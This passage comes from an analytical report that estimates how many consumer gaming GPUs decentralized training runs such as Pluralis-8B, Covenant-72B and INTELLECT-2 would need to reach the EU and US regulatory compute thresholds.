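This is 30 TFLOP/s, about 10% of the average rated speed of the contributors' cards. Some of the idleness was deliberate, because Pluralis kept more cards in the body stages than it needed so that departures would not slow the run. The tail stage also limited the speed of all the others. A better-balanced fleet could therefore get more computation from the same cards.

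### From the home rate to a number of cards

At 21% of its 16-bit peak of 209.5 TFLOP/s, an RTX 5090 performs about 44 TFLOP/s of useful training. In the standard 100-day run, that comes to:

**4.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP**

Reaching the EU threshold then takes about 26,000 cards. An RTX 4090 at the same utilization would deliver about 35 TFLOP/s, which raises the number to 33,000. In the table, the numbers for cards that run only eight hours a day are three times as high.

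| Training compute | RTX 5090, all day | RTX 4090, all day | RTX 5090, 8 hours a day | RTX 4090, 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 260 | 330 | 790 | 1,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2,600 | 3,300 | 7,900 | 10,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 26,000 | 33,000 | 79,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 263,000 | 334,000 | 789,000 | 1 million |

*Cards needed for a 100-day run at the home rate.*

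The home rate is less than a quarter of Luo and colleagues' cluster rate. Slow connections explain only part of the gap, because the home rate is about a third of the 141 TFLOP/s estimated for 16-bit training in that cluster.

If a home RTX 5090 achieved only the 30 TFLOP/s estimated for contributors' cards, reaching the EU threshold would take about 39,000 cards. That number may be more realistic for a fleet not built around a company's own well-connected hardware.

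Useful speed was only weakly related to rated speed in this run, although the figures for the RTX 4090 assume that the two rise in proportion. Nvidia's L40S data-center card, rated at 362 TFLOP/s, processed 108 sequences per minute, while the RTX PRO 6000, which is rated much higher, processed 95. Latency seems to have mattered more. Cards with the shortest delays processed 98 sequences per minute and those with the longest processed 58, although some of this gap arose because the best-connected machines also tended to have professional cards. Bandwidth above the required 200 Mbit/s made no difference. Over the internet, RTX 4090s might therefore do almost as well as RTX 5090s, and a faster gaming card might reduce the number of cards needed by less than its rated speed implies.

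All these numbers also depend on Agora working as well with 26,000 cards as it did with about 100. Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models make the communication easier. Doubling a model's width doubles the data crossing each stage boundary but quadruples the computing in each layer, so the cards have more time to transfer data while they compute.

Coordination, however, becomes harder as the number of cards grows. Agora's cards found one another through a shared directory spread across the participating machines, and lookups took about ten times as long once contributors joined. Dividing 26,000 cards among seven stages would give about 3,700 copies of each stage. A larger model would have more stages and so fewer copies of each, but still far more than the 16 in this run. Model quality tends to fall as the number of copies grows.

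### Cards that run eight hours a day

In Pluralis-8B, a returning card took almost seven hours to catch up with the others. It spent 400 steps of 50 seconds each receiving averaged parameters without processing text, then another 100 steps processing text before its results counted. Multiplying by three assumes instead that a card resumes useful work as soon as its owner switches it on.

A card that was on for eight hours a day would therefore have contributed for only about one hour a day. At that rate, reaching the EU threshold in 100 days would take about 600,000 RTX 5090s, compared with the 79,000 in the table.

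Pluralis has since shortened this phase. According to its *Running Agora* guide, a card running a newer version of the software needs only 50 steps to catch up and 20 to warm up. At 50 seconds per step, that would take about an hour and reduce the fleet to 90,000 cards. But the guide still tells users to expect several hours before their card contributes fully, so the actual number of cards would probably be higher.

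The 2026 run offers little evidence on how a fleet would perform if owners switched their cards on and off every day. About 61 contributor cards were connected at any moment and about 70 different ones on a typical day, so most must have run around the clock. The average stay was about three days. If cards followed their owners' daily routines, the latency limit would make the swings in the number of connected cards larger, because a fleet confined to one continent covers only a few time zones and many owners would switch their cards off at similar hours.

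### Earlier and later runs

Pluralis had already trained a model, Node0-7.5B, over the internet in 2025. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the run lasted more than three weeks and involved over 1,700 cards and 303 active participants. It processed only 36.6 billion tokens, equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. It averaged at most about 20,000 tokens per second, so Pluralis-8B was more than eight times as fast with far fewer cards.

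Much of the improvement probably came from better software. In Node0, cards had to exchange compressed gradients and wait for one another at every step, whereas Pluralis-8B averaged parameters in the background. Stricter admission requirements must have helped too, since many Node0 participants had connections below 100 Mbit/s. The number of people who join such a run therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much training it accomplishes.

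In September 2026, Pluralis tested a revised version of Agora on a larger model, Pluralis-13B. Cards now send intermediate results directly to one another instead of through a trainer, and a new metadata store coordinates them. Both changes address obstacles to using more cards. But the test trained the model on only 62.4 billion tokens, using about 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a fifth of the 2026 public run.

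Pluralis-8B is therefore still the company's largest run. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 365 times the compute used to train it, or 325 times by the team's own measurement. At its steady speed, the fleet would need 36 years to reach the threshold. To reach it in 100 days, the fleet would have to be about 130 times as fast.

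## Covenant-72B: fitting a threshold-sized model onto small cards

Pluralis-8B ended well below the Commission's 10^23 criterion. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, passed it almost five times over. Covenant AI, an organization that develops AI on top of a blockchain, announced the model in March 2026 after training it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. The formula based on model size gives:

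**6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP**

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest collaborative pretraining over the internet, and no later run of this kind is known to have used more compute. The EU threshold is 21 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

Some projects have more parameters than Covenant-72B but have achieved less. Macrocosmos trained the 100-billion-parameter Orion-100B on GPUs in five American data centers, but stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*. That run used 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about one seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's total. The company 0G compares its 107-billion-parameter DiLoCoX with Covenant-72B, but describes DiLoCoX as a training framework, not a finished model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter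 Training Run* (2026) reports plans to train a trillion-parameter model on the network that trained Covenant-72B. If all the parameters were active for every token, training on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

### One peer in gaming cards

Each participant, or peer, in Covenant-72B's training had to bring at least eight B200s, data-center GPUs one generation newer than the H100, so the run is not direct evidence for gaming cards. Cruz puts the rent for eight B200s at about $50 per hour. An average of 16.9 peers contributed to each model update, which comes to about 135 GPUs at eight per peer.

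A B200 has 180 GB of memory, and Nvidia rates it at about 2,250 TFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic. A peer therefore matched 86 RTX 5090s in rated speed and 45 in memory.

The peers used only part of that speed. Each one processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step and had 20 minutes for 30 steps:

**6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × 192 × 2,048 × 30 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s**

This is about 530 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 24% of the 16-bit peak. It would take 22 RTX 5090s at the cluster rate, or 97 at the home rate, to match one peer's throughput. But 22 cards have only 704 GB of memory, and training a model of this size normally takes about 1,150 GB, the capacity of 36 cards.

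Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of 94.5%, which is the share of time that peers spent training rather than exchanging updates. Using this figure as the utilization in the hardware formula would overstate the training done about fourfold. The same settings imply that the whole network ran at about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s and needed about 80 days. Epoch AI gives the network's speed as 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which would have finished the run in six days and is probably closer to the hardware's rated peak.

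### DiLoCo and compressed updates

Epoch AI calculates that, at a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, replicas could combine their gradients within ten minutes only if the model had at most about 600 million parameters.

DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges rare. All replicas start a round with the same parameters, and each trains separately on its own text for a number of steps. Each replica then computes the change in its parameters since the start of the round, and the network averages these changes. A second optimizer applies the average to the shared model as if it were one large gradient, usually with momentum from earlier rounds. In Covenant-72B, a round had 30 steps, so peers communicated one-thirtieth as often as in ordinary training.

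The peers also compressed what they sent. In every block of 4,096 parameters, a peer picked the 64 largest changes and sent each as a 2-bit value with a 12-bit position. That takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The peer kept the remainder in a buffer and added it to its next update, so small changes were delayed rather than lost. For the whole model, this shrank an update from 288 GB to about 2 GB.

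Each peer uploaded its update to cloud storage and downloaded those of all the others. With 20 peers, this took 70 seconds on average. Lidin and colleagues give the speeds as no more than 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down per node. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 20 updates come to 39 GB, which would take more than ten minutes to download at 500 Mbit/s. They roughly fit if the limits applied to each GPU, which would give a peer about 4 Gbit/s. If the limits applied to the whole peer, it would have spent only about 60% of its time training.

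On a 200 Mbit/s home connection, the download would take 26 minutes, longer than the training between exchanges. A replica split across 36 gaming cards in different homes would finish in about 45 seconds, because each card exchanges only its own part of the model and the cards download in parallel. Cruz makes the same point about Orion-100B's pipeline.

The download still grows with the number of replicas. The method in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) avoids this by having each replica exchange parameters with only one or two randomly chosen others per round. With 30 steps between exchanges, models trained this way came close to DiLoCo's quality.

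Anyone with the hardware could join Covenant-72B, so the network had to check contributions. A validator tested some of the updates on small samples of text to see whether they improved the model. To catch peers that copied someone else's work, it also checked how much an update improved the model on the peer's assigned text compared with other text. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates, but only 16.9 had theirs added to the model, partly because the organizers capped the number at 20 and wanted replacements ready. A similar network would have to recruit about 44% more hardware than the training formula implies.

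### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters: K2, from the open-source project LLM360, and LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. The compute figures below are calculated from each model's parameter and token counts.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
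| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Average of all seven tests | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

*Accuracy in percent, except for training compute.*

Covenant-72B matches K2 overall and comes within two points of LLaMA-2-70B with 57% of the compute. However, it learned from newer, better-filtered web text than LLaMA-2-70B, and its last phase included instructions, code and mathematics, so these results do not rule out a loss of quality from training over the internet. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use the model in 2023 or 2024, but that it looks somewhat old-fashioned in 2026.

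### The size of a model at the threshold

Developers usually increase a model's size and its training text together. A common rule, from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is then 6 × parameters × 20 × parameters, which gives:

**parameters = √(training compute ÷ 120)**

Training takes far more memory than storing the finished model. With Adam, the usual optimizer, each parameter needs about 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for two running averages that determine how much the parameter changes. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, enough to hold these values for 2 billion parameters.

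| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Training state | RTX 5090s per replica | With optimizer data in main memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.5 TB | 46 | 12 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 4.6 TB | 145 | 37 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 14.6 TB | 457 | 115 |

These are minimums, because the cards also need room for intermediate results. However, training can use less than 16 bytes per parameter. Orion-100B split each replica across 16 A100s with 80 GB each, which gives 12.8 bytes per parameter for everything, including intermediate results. At that rate, the 289-billion-parameter model would fit on 116 RTX 5090s.

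Orion-100B also shows that a long pipeline of single GPUs can train a large model over ordinary network links. Its GPUs spent 82% of the time training and averaged 31% of their peak speed while training. But they were data-center GPUs in data centers, with a median download speed of 1.3 Gbit/s. Cruz lists gaming cards as a later step, after mixed hardware, interruptible machines and open participation.

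Adding stages only helps as long as each card can hold at least one layer. Orion-100B has 90 layers. If the 289-billion-parameter model had the same number, each layer would have 3.2 billion parameters and 51 GB of training state, too much for an RTX 5090. The developer could make the layers smaller by making the model deeper and narrower. Tensor parallelism would also work, but it needs too much communication to be practical between homes.

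Moving data to the computer's main memory, as the LLMQ software does, is easier. The card uses the parameters and gradients throughout a step, but the optimizer data only at the end. Keeping the optimizer's 12 bytes per parameter in main memory leaves 4 on the card, which gives the last column of the table. Covenant-72B's peers did something similar even with 1,440 GB of GPU memory. They moved the buffer of unsent changes off the GPUs during training and swapped it with the optimizer data when it was time to communicate.

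For the EU-sized model, each of the 37 computers would need about 94 GB of main memory for the optimizer data alone. Pluralis asked contributors for 80 GB in total, and few gaming PCs have even that much. Moving the data to the card and back is a smaller problem, because it takes only a few seconds of each step if the model updates once every 50 seconds, as Pluralis-8B did.

### A smaller model and much more text

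A developer could avoid most of the memory problem by training a small model for longer. With 8.6 billion parameters, the size of Pluralis-8B, reaching the EU threshold would take:

**10^25 ÷ (6 × 8.6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.94 × 10^14 tokens**

The run would need 194 trillion tokens, or about 22,500 per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the world's stock of public human-written text, adjusted for quality and repetition, is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The run would therefore need about two-thirds of that stock by the central estimate, and might need more than exists. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 1,940 trillion tokens, which is above the top of the range.

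Current open projects use far less text. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a run that began in August 2026 and is due to train on 18 trillion tokens. With a similar amount of text, the 8.6-billion-parameter model could reach about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a small model is therefore a realistic way to reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but hardly the EU threshold.

Synthetic text could make up the shortage. The compute used to generate non-public text counts toward the EU total, so the run would cross the threshold with somewhat fewer training tokens.

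### What mixture-of-experts models change

The Marin model, like DeepSeek-V3, is a mixture of experts. It has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token. Its planned training compute is 6 × (2.3 × 10^10 active parameters) × (1.8 × 10^13 tokens), or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU threshold.

Such a model is harder to fit onto gaming cards. All 535 billion parameters take up memory, and at 16 bytes each they would fill 268 RTX 5090s. A dense model trained with the same compute on 20 tokens per parameter would have 144 billion parameters and fill 72 cards.

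A mixture-of-experts model also needs more text to reach a threshold. With 23 billion active parameters, it reaches 10^25 FLOP after 72 trillion tokens, four times as many as Marin plans to use. Developers accept these drawbacks because the model learns more per operation. In an earlier Marin run with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, the mixture-of-experts design was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as the team's dense models, but the actual speedup on Google's TPU v4 chips was 3.6 times.

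A mixture-of-experts design might suit scattered hardware in one respect, because some experimental methods that Epoch AI reviews place different experts on different computers, so no participant has to hold the whole model. None of the large internet runs so far has used these methods.

### The cost of many replicas

Reaching the EU threshold at the home rate would take 26,000 RTX 5090s. In groups of 145, they would form about 180 replicas. Keeping the optimizer data in main memory would reduce the group size to 37 and allow about 700 replicas. Covenant-72B never combined more than 20 replicas.

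The number of replicas matters because when replicas have drifted apart, averaging their changes partly cancels what each has learned. If the total batch stays the same, each replica also sees less text per step, which makes its changes noisier. Epoch AI reports, from a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues, that going from one to eight replicas has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. It extrapolates this to a factor of 6 at 10,000 replicas, assuming that every eightfold increase reduces effective compute by another factor of 1.5. On that assumption, the factor would be about 2.8 for 180 replicas and 3.6 for 700.

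Results from Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) suggest that the penalty grows faster than this with plain DiLoCo. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, they trained small models with up to 128 replicas, synchronizing every 30 steps. With 64 replicas, a 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.863 (lower is better). A 178-million-parameter model trained the ordinary way reached 2.881 with about one-eighth of the compute, so spreading the larger run over 64 replicas wasted most of its compute.

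The same paper introduces IsoLoCo, which changes how the network combines updates. In plain averaging, a few directions of change that many replicas share can dominate the result. IsoLoCo gives all directions in the averaged update equal strength, and the loss rises much more slowly as the number of replicas grows.

We can convert the losses into compute by comparing them with those of the two ordinary runs, assuming that loss falls steadily with each doubling of compute between the two runs.

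| Replicas | Extrapolated from 1.5 at eight | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | less than 1 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.9 | about 1 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 2.0 |

*Compute penalty relative to ordinary training. The last two columns are estimates for a 512-million-parameter model.*

The DiLoCo estimate for eight replicas agrees with the earlier finding, but at 64 replicas the penalty is three times the extrapolated value. IsoLoCo lowers it to about 2. Horoi and colleagues tested 128 replicas only on the 178-million-parameter model, where the loss was 16.5% higher with DiLoCo than in ordinary training and 9.7% higher with IsoLoCo.

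A model at the EU threshold would have more than 500 times as many parameters as the larger of these models, and the penalty from using many replicas seems to shrink as models grow. With 64 replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 10.9% above that of ordinary training for the smaller model and 8.7% above for the larger one. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team found that training with eight replicas matched ordinary training on benchmarks for dense models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and for two mixture-of-experts models. Pluralis-8B had 8 to 16 copies of most stages, and Avraham and colleagues report that it finished within a small margin of a comparable centralized run.

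Other results are less encouraging for home networks, which need long gaps between exchanges. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) finds that going from 100 to 1,000 steps between exchanges barely affects a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably harms one with 600 million. Adding replicas also raises the loss, even when communication overlaps with computation. In *LACCO* (2026), a method that uses this overlap stays within 1% of DiLoCo's loss on a 134-million-parameter model, but with both methods the loss rises by about 7% between 2 and 16 replicas.

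Nobody has tested 180 replicas of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. A penalty of 2 to 3 is a reasonable guess if improved averaging works at that size, but plain DiLoCo could do much worse. A cluster with a fast network avoids this penalty because its replicas can combine gradients after every step.

### Raw and effective compute

Thresholds apply to raw compute. Effective compute is the amount an ordinary single-site run would need to produce an equally good model. The replica penalty lowers effective compute but doesn't change the raw compute that counts toward the threshold.

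A model can exceed the Commission's 10^23 FLOP criterion and still score lower on benchmarks than a model below it. Nous Research trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, over the internet. A checkpoint trained on 1.2 trillion tokens had used about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost three times the criterion. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, it averaged 49% and scored no better than random guessing on MMLU. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B averaged 61% with 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the criterion. The two models also differ in training data and methods, so training over the internet may not be the main cause of the gap.

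An undersized model also uses compute inefficiently. Training the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 194 trillion tokens would reach the EU threshold. By the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their experiments, however, it would be about as good as a well-proportioned model trained with 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-sixth as much compute. The formula is uncertain so far outside the range of the experiments, but extra text clearly cannot fully make up for too few parameters.

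Mixture-of-experts architectures and better training data produce a better model from the same number of operations, so a scattered run that used them could make up for some or all of its replica penalty. But an ordinary run could use them too and would keep its advantage.

With the penalty, a home fleet needs more compute to produce a model as good as an ordinary run of 10^25 FLOP than to cross the EU threshold, a difference the formula doesn't account for. If the penalty is 2.8, matching that run in 100 days would take about 73,000 RTX 5090s instead of 26,000, and the fleet would cross the threshold after about 36 days.

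## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning on scattered cards

Pretraining over the internet is difficult because the cards have to keep exchanging intermediate results or updates. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, needs far less communication. Most of the hardware generates answers, and a computer can do that alone once it has a copy of the weights. It downloads new weights from time to time and sends back its answers as text, at only kilobytes per answer.

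Prime Intellect, a company that develops software for training over the internet, tried this with a large model in spring 2025. It started from QwQ-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and trained it further on math and programming problems. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two main experiments run within about two weeks, one with shorter answers and one with longer answers.

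### How the run worked

Outside contributors' machines generated answers, and a trusted cluster used them to update the model. In each round, the contributors' machines produced 16 answers to each of 256 questions. They scored each answer 1 or 0 by comparing it with a known solution or running its code through tests, then subtracted a penalty if it missed a requested length. The cluster then updated the model to make the higher-scoring answers to each question more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. If all 16 answers had the same score, there was nothing to compare, so the system discarded them and requested more.

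The contributors always generated answers with slightly outdated weights. Each new version of the model was 62 GB and took 14 minutes on average to reach them through relay servers. Meanwhile, they kept using a version at least two steps behind, and the cluster trained on answers it already had. Each round took the cluster about 22 minutes. In the experiment with shorter answers, enough new answers were ready 22 minutes after each broadcast, so neither side waited long for the other.

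Outdated weights do little harm as long as the delay is short. In a preliminary test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a delay of up to four steps made no difference to the rewards. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tolerated a delay of up to six steps, but training could become unstable at 11. On a 200 Mbit/s home connection, downloading 62 GB takes 41 minutes, or about two rounds, which is within the tolerable range.

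The training improved the model only slightly. Its score on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, while its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues say the gains were small because Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B extensively with reinforcement learning.

### How Prime Intellect checked the answers

Anyone could contribute, so Prime Intellect had to expect cheating. A contributor could save work by running a smaller or compressed model, cutting answers short, or picking easy questions.

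To detect a substituted model, each machine recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then ran a random sample of the finished answers through the correct model and compared the results. Checking an answer this way is up to 100 times as fast as generating it, because the validator can process all the tokens at once. Other tests checked for improbable endings and for tokens that the correct model would rarely choose. A fixed formula assigned the questions. If a submission failed, the system rejected it and expelled the machine that had sent it.

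These checks also affect which gaming cards can take part. They detect compressed (quantized) models, and INTELLECT-2 used 16-bit weights, which do not fit on even two RTX 5090s. Prime Intellect's launch post, *INTELLECT-2*, gives a machine with four RTX 3090s, which have 96 GB of memory in total, as an example of sufficient hardware. The post also describes how weaker machines would get questions with shorter answers so that they could keep up.

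### Who contributed

It is not known whether any contributor used gaming cards. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors, mostly by online pseudonym, without listing their hardware. The only contributor machines they identify by type are "full H100 nodes", which are data-center servers.

Epoch AI puts the number of nodes at more than 800. If the 18 names cover most of the contributors, each supplied dozens of nodes on average, which suggests they were companies or people renting servers rather than owners of a single gaming PC. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that strangers can supply the answers for reinforcement learning, but not that they can do it on gaming cards.

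### Four times the compute

According to the paper, the contributors used about 4.5 times as many operations as the training cluster, although another passage gives the ratio as roughly four. It is unclear whether these figures count operations actually performed. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so at a ratio of 4.5 the contributors would have generated 13.5 tokens for every token used in training. The system would then have had to discard more than nine answers in ten, which seems a lot for questions the team had selected for suitable difficulty.

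The ratio may instead compare the machines' rated speeds. Generation uses hardware less efficiently than training, so it takes up a larger share of GPU time than of operations.

INTELLECT-2 was a small run, even at the stated ratio. With answers of 4,000 tokens, a round takes about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP for training and generation together. Two weeks of uninterrupted rounds would total about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than one six-hundredth of the EU threshold.

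### Why generation is slow

A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the card has to read all the weights from its memory. An RTX 5090 reads up to 1.8 TB per second. A model with 34 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, takes up about 20 GB, so the card can read it at most 90 times per second. When generating a single answer, the card can therefore produce at most 90 tokens per second, which uses about 3% of its peak 16-bit computing speed.

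Working on many answers at once is more efficient because the card reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. But the card also has to store intermediate results for every token so far. For QwQ-32B, these take about 1 GB per 4,000-token answer, so an RTX 5090 holding 20 GB of weights has room for only about a dozen such answers.

The hosting company GigaGPU reports speeds for CodeLlama 34B, a model of about the right size, in 4-bit form on one RTX 5090. The card generates 38 tokens per second for a single request and 210 for 32 simultaneous requests. The second figure gives:

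**2 × (3.4 × 10^10) × 210 ≈ 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s**

This is 14 TFLOP/s, or 7% of the 16-bit peak. In 100 days, one card would perform about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

A training run by Song and colleagues provides a real-world check. They trained QwQ-32B on answers generated by 76 RTX 5090s connected over a wide-area network, while eight H100s updated the model. The run cost $1,826 at hourly rental prices of $0.35 per RTX 5090 and $2.90 per H100, so it must have lasted about 37 hours. In that time the RTX 5090s generated roughly 1.6 billion tokens. Each card averaged 163 tokens per second, or about 10 TFLOP/s.

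*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) measured two other models in 4-bit form, with answers of at most 256 tokens.

| Model and source | Tokens per second per card | TFLOP/s per card | Share of 16-bit peak | Cards for 10^24 FLOP | Cards for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, training run (Song and colleagues) | 163 | 10 | 5% | 11,000 | 111,000 |
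| CodeLlama 34B, 32 requests (GigaGPU) | 210 | 14 | 7% | 8,100 | 81,000 |
| Gemma3-27B on two cards, 32 requests (Knoop and Holtmann) | 316 | 17 | 8% | 6,800 | 68,000 |
| Qwen3-8B, 128 requests (Knoop and Holtmann) | 6,894 | 113 | 54% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

*RTX 5090 cards needed to add the given amount of compute by generating answers for 100 days.*

The first row is the most realistic for reasoning models because it comes from reinforcement learning with long answers. The last row shows how much depends on the model and the task. A small model leaves memory free for many short answers at once, and the peak speed of 4-bit arithmetic is eight times that of 16-bit.

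A utilization of 5–8% is low but not unusual. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5–20% for reinforcement learning on data-center GPUs, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. A developer who entered 40% in the hardware formula for a fleet running at 5% would overstate its operations eightfold.

### Easier to scatter, but slower to reach a threshold

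A card generating answers runs at 10 TFLOP/s, less than a quarter of the home rate of 44 TFLOP/s for pretraining. The 26,000 cards that could reach the EU threshold by pretraining would add only about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP by generating answers. Reaching 10^25 FLOP this way would take 266 million card-hours, or $93 million at $0.35 per hour.

Generation suits the daily routine of home users better because a returning card can resume work sooner. In Pluralis-8B, a returning card needed almost seven hours to catch up. A card that generates answers only has to download the current weights, which takes about 13 minutes for a 20 GB model at 200 Mbit/s. If cards ran eight hours a day, reaching 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about three times as many cards as running around the clock, or about 330,000.

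The cards also need a cluster to train the model on the answers they generate, and so far that cluster has been in one place. In the run by Song and colleagues, training on every answer once would take three times as many operations as generating it. To reach a total of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, the same setup would need about 28,000 RTX 5090s and a cluster of 2,900 H100s. At INTELLECT-2's stated ratio of 4.5 operations for generation to one for training, it would need about 91,000 RTX 5090s and 700 H100s. Discarding more answers shrinks the cluster, the part a regulator could find most easily, but requires many more gaming cards. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest using DiLoCo to spread the training across several sites as future work.

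### Whether the operations count

Generating the answers most likely counts toward the EU threshold but not toward the 10^23 criterion. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in its total but does not specify whether that covers generating the answers or only the updates. Counting both seems the more natural reading, since this kind of training requires answers. At INTELLECT-2's stated ratio, leaving out generation would remove 82% of the operations.

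The base model's compute also counts toward the EU threshold. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5, the model behind QwQ-32B, on up to 18 trillion tokens, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version. A group that started from it would need another 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP to cross the threshold, which would take about 72,000 RTX 5090s if they only generated answers. The group could become the provider of a modified model at one-third of the original compute, which would take about 13,000 cards. INTELLECT-2 used less than 1% of the original compute.

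### The share of reinforcement learning in frontier training

Scattered cards could do more of the work of training a model as reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of it. That share has grown, but the leading developers do not regularly publish it. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that these developers are focused on increasing compute for reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series.

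Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) goes further and asserts that training after pretraining now takes more compute than pretraining at frontier labs. Its clearest example is Composer 1.5, a model by the coding-software company Cursor, which reportedly used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. One company's model is weak evidence for the whole industry, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says that data on how reinforcement learning scales is limited.

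### Later runs

The run by Song and colleagues shows most clearly that gaming cards can do this work, although the team ran the cards itself rather than recruiting volunteers. For a model with 8 billion parameters, moving generation from A100s to RTX 5090s cut the cost by about a third at the same accuracy. For QwQ-32B, replacing ten H100s with 76 RTX 5090s saved only 4.6%. That saving would disappear if an RTX 5090 cost more than $0.38 per hour, and most rental companies charge more than that.

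Distributing the weights is the main network problem, and newer systems reduce it. In Song and colleagues' system, each machine passes the weights on to another as it receives them, so the trainer does not have to send every copy itself. *AuroraRL* (2026) sends only the weights that have changed, about 1% per step. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that would cut the download on a home connection from 41 minutes to about one minute.

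Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a 36-billion-parameter model that the company trained over the internet after pretraining. The model performed better than a version trained in the ordinary way. But the training used 24 nodes in data centers, and the company does not describe it as reinforcement learning.

Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, combined fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a larger scale than INTELLECT-2, but the company trained it in one cluster rather than on scattered hardware. Epoch AI still expects INTELLECT-3's success to help make larger decentralized runs possible, since its training method also tolerates outdated weights.

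## Folding@home and Ethereum mining: fleet size, electricity and pay

Reaching the EU threshold at the home rate takes 26,000 RTX 5090s, and reaching the American thresholds takes 263,000. No training run over the internet has attracted more than about 2,000 machines, but two earlier projects gathered far more graphics cards for other purposes. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, had about 280,000 at its peak in spring 2020. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people to run graphics cards until September 2022, had millions.

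### Folding@home in 2020

Folding@home's volunteers install a program that downloads a small piece of a simulation, runs it and sends back the result. About 30,000 devices took part at the start of 2020. When the project turned to the coronavirus, more than 400,000 others joined within two weeks, according to Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*. In a tweet on 13 April, reproduced in Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer*, the project put its speed at about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined.

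Epoch AI uses this peak to estimate how large a scattered training run could become:

**2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP**

The result is twice the EU threshold and similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. But the published speed overstates what the same machines could have done in training.

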